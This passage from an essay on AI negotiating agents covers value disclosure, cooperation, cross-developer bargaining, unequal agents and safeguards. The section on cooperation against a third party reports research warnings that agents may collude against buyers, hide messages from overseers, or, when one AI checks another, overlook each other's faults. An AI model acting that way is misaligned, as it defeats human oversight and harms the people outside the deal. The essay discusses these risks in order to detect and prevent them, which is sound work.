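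| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Knowing another trader's exact values helps an agent find a good trade, but it also helps the agent work out how much it can demand. In the auction, nearly every pair of traders could have made a good deal. But when the models had exact values, all ten asked for more as sellers and nine offered less as buyers, so many pairs failed to trade even though they knew each other's values.

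Exact values helped more when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, they improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol almost unchanged. GPT-5.1, for example, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gains. The argument from failed deals is therefore much stronger for negotiating a contract with many clauses than for haggling over one price.

### Telling cooperators from defectors

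A second argument concerns repeated dealings, where cooperation lasts only if agents do better by cooperating than by defecting. That requires others to treat cooperators better than defectors, which they can do only if they can tell the two apart.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier show roughly how well agents must tell cooperators from defectors for cooperation to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent trusts a cooperator with probability t and a defector with probability f, and cooperates only with those it trusts. A cooperator that responds in kind gets 3 points if the agent trusts it and 1 if not, an average of 1 + 2t. A defector gets 5 or 1, an average of 1 + 4f. Cooperating earns more only if t is more than twice f. If the agent trusts 90% of cooperators, for example, it must trust fewer than 45% of defectors.

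That standard is low, and tit-for-tat can meet it without modelling the other player. Dafoe and colleagues attribute its success to being nice, forgiving, easy to provoke and clear. Clarity makes a player easy to predict, so cooperation may depend as much on being predictable as on predicting others. Deeper reasoning can even undermine cooperation. If two players know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma remain, and each can follow the other's reasoning far enough, they defect from the start. Players who reason less deeply may keep cooperating.

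But current agents may not meet even that low requirement in a negotiation, where cooperative moves are harder to recognise. In the TERMS-Bench tests, the best language model identified which of three stances a co-player had taken 46% of the time. If its errors were evenly spread, it would label 46% of conciliatory co-players as conciliatory, along with 27% of aggressive ones. The ratio between these is 1.7, while the example requires more than 2. The comparison is rough, because a stance isn't the same as a decision to cooperate or defect.

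Dafoe and colleagues add that keeping up cooperation is easier than starting it. Players who already cooperate know from experience that it works, while players stuck in mutual defection have to imagine an arrangement they have never tried. Simple reciprocity helps them little, because two tit-for-tat players who are both defecting will keep defecting. An agent with a model of its co-player could work out that a single generous offer would change the pattern.

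### Strangers from different developers

Agents that train together can develop shared habits, but rival companies rarely train their agents together. These agents will still meet, so they will have to learn one another's habits while interacting. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars of different brands that need to drive in a close convoy. According to Hammond and colleagues, developers were still building and testing their systems in isolation in 2025, even though those systems would soon interact.

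Bargaining habits differ between models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from three companies bargained over supply contracts. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the gain averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. When top models from different companies played each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

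Despite these differences, the agents reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the Bayesian equilibrium. With discounting, they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gain to this delay. Many of these negotiations were between copies of the same model, so unfamiliarity can't explain all of the delay.

Inference may not be the easiest way to prevent miscoordination. Drivers follow a rule about which side of the road to use instead of inferring it, and developers could similarly agree on standards for their agents. Hammond and colleagues list communication and shared conventions as remedies, alongside modelling other agents.

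Standards work well where everybody wants to coordinate and the designers foresaw the situation, but they help less with bargaining. The alternating-offers protocol sets whose turn it is but not who should concede, and each side has a reason to understate how far it can concede. Developers could agree in advance on a rule for a fair split, but to apply it the agents would still need to know how much the other side values each outcome.

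### Unequal representatives

Companies already use negotiating agents. Walmart uses software from the firm Pactum to bargain with thousands of suppliers over small contracts, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies trying to decide how much authority to give such software.

This ability can also affect who gains from a negotiation. People and firms will have agents of unequal skill. If the more skilled agent is better at inferring its co-player's strategy, it can take a larger share, and people who don't notice the loss have no reason to switch agents or complain. Unlike the other three arguments, this one gives people who care about cooperation a reason to monitor who has better predictors, but no reason to build them.

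Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some of the best evidence. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let agents bargain for them for a week with no human involvement. The market that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

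For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12% or 13% of the average price of about $20. People hardly noticed, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

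The size of the advantage varies. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study of retail prices in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than buyers with equally capable ones. A weak agent can also harm its user through its own mistakes. One buyer in that study wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent bought it for $900.

None of these results shows that the stronger agents won by predicting their co-players better, and they may have made fewer mistakes instead. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), each agent traded books on behalf of an employee after a five-minute chat with them. Given two books, the agents picked the one their employee preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the employees they represented, rather than because they traded badly.

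General capability doesn't always decide the outcome either. Qwen's top model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. Toughness doesn't guarantee success. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) first reported an MIT competition between agents that people had designed through written instructions. Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best. The competition grew to more than 180,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports that a ruthless agent did not do best.

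Personalised pricing better isolates the effect of inference, because the seller changes only how it estimates what each customer will pay. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and reduced customers' total gain by 23%, though more than 60% of customers got a lower price. Better inference about values can therefore shift gains towards the side that has it, even when most people on the other side pay less.

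People with weaker agents may not be able to compensate by giving better instructions. In Anthropic's first market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices. In Anthropic's book market, the choice of model also mattered more than the instructions.

### Cooperation against a third party

An agent can use the same prediction of its co-player to find a fair deal, to exploit one that concedes easily, or to join forces with it against somebody else. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although other people want them to compete, as in a market. Better mutual prediction may reduce miscoordination and conflict while making collusion more likely.

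Suppose two sellers can each supply a part for $40, and a buyer who needs one part a month would pay up to $100. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to $40, and the buyer gets nearly all of the $60 gain. Now suppose each seller predicts that its rival will ask $90 as long as they both do, and will otherwise drop to $40 for good. If both ask $90, the buyer chooses between them at random, so each can expect a profit of $25 a month. A seller that asked $89 instead would make $49 once and almost nothing afterwards, which is worthwhile only if it values next month's profit at less than about half of this month's.

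This is a clear case of cooperation between the sellers. Their Nash bargaining score rises from almost zero to 625, but it doesn't include the buyer's losses. The sellers can do this without exchanging messages, so a ban on secret communication wouldn't stop them. In simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

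Hammond and colleagues also warn about steganography, in which agents hide messages inside innocent-looking text, and about collusion in safety schemes where one AI system checks another. The two systems could overlook each other's faults if each expected the other to do the same. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on detecting collusion, and *Colosseum* (2026) is one attempt to audit groups of agents for it.

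### Conditions for beneficial use

Giving agents some concern for their co-players is the most obvious safeguard. In the ten-point game, an agent that knew its co-player's type and gave some weight to the co-player's payoff produced the best total. But somebody who hires an agent usually wants it on their side. According to Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026), Anthropic has consulted law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other party. Concern for a co-player can also make collusion worse by giving two sellers even less reason to undercut each other, so it would have to extend to the buyer too.

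Verifiable commitments can help agents that don't trust each other, provided they verify the right thing. Xie considers a seller and a buyer whose agents follow the same fairness rule but hold different beliefs. Suppose both insist on splitting the gain equally, and the seller's cost is $40. If the seller's agent estimates the buyer's value at $100, it asks for $70. If the buyer's agent estimates that value at $60, it offers $50, and there is no deal. Because the two sides disagree about the value, evidence for the $100 estimate might help, but proof that the seller's agent follows the equal-split rule wouldn't. Xie also finds that sellers may provide too little verification when much of the benefit goes to others, and too much when it helps them extract more from buyers.

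Another drawback of commitments is that a player that can bind itself to a promise can usually also bind itself to a threat. Hammond and colleagues therefore include limits on commitment power among their remedies for extortion and mistaken commitments, along with human oversight and transparency between agents.

Disclosure has more experimental evidence behind it, and the evidence favours telling agents enough to find a good deal, but not always everything. When Erdogan and colleagues gave copies of GPT-5.1 each other's exact limits in a four-message price negotiation, the deal rate rose from 70% to 93%, but the deals became far less equal. On a scale where an even split scores 1, the average fell from 0.84, the score of a 70–30 split, to 0.24, the score of a 94–6 split. Allowing more messages made deals more equal for some models. When copies of Claude Opus 5.5 knew each other's exact limits,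 their deals scored 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

A mediator can separate finding a good trade from bargaining over it. In another test, Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents' exact values to a mediator that proposed the trade with the largest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. The results were close to the best possible, whereas agents who negotiated directly in the same markets did better with rankings alone than with exact values. In practice, people would have to trust the mediator with their limits, and each would still have a reason to misstate them. The experiment avoided this problem by supplying the true values.

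Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest auctions as a fair way to divide resources among agents. The auction's design and how much it discloses would matter a great deal, because some models lost a lot in the double auction when they had full information.

Developers need to test agents against varied co-players to find such problems before deployment. Hammond and colleagues recommend such tests, partly because competition between developers may favour agents with undesirable traits. Erdogan and colleagues paired four different models with one another and found that exact information improved price bargaining for all six pairs when there was little to gain. When there was a lot to gain, it hurt all three pairs that included GPT-5.1, by 13 to 28 percentage points. A developer who tested only one kind of market would have missed one of these effects. To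 catch collusion, the tests would also have to measure what people outside the deal lose.
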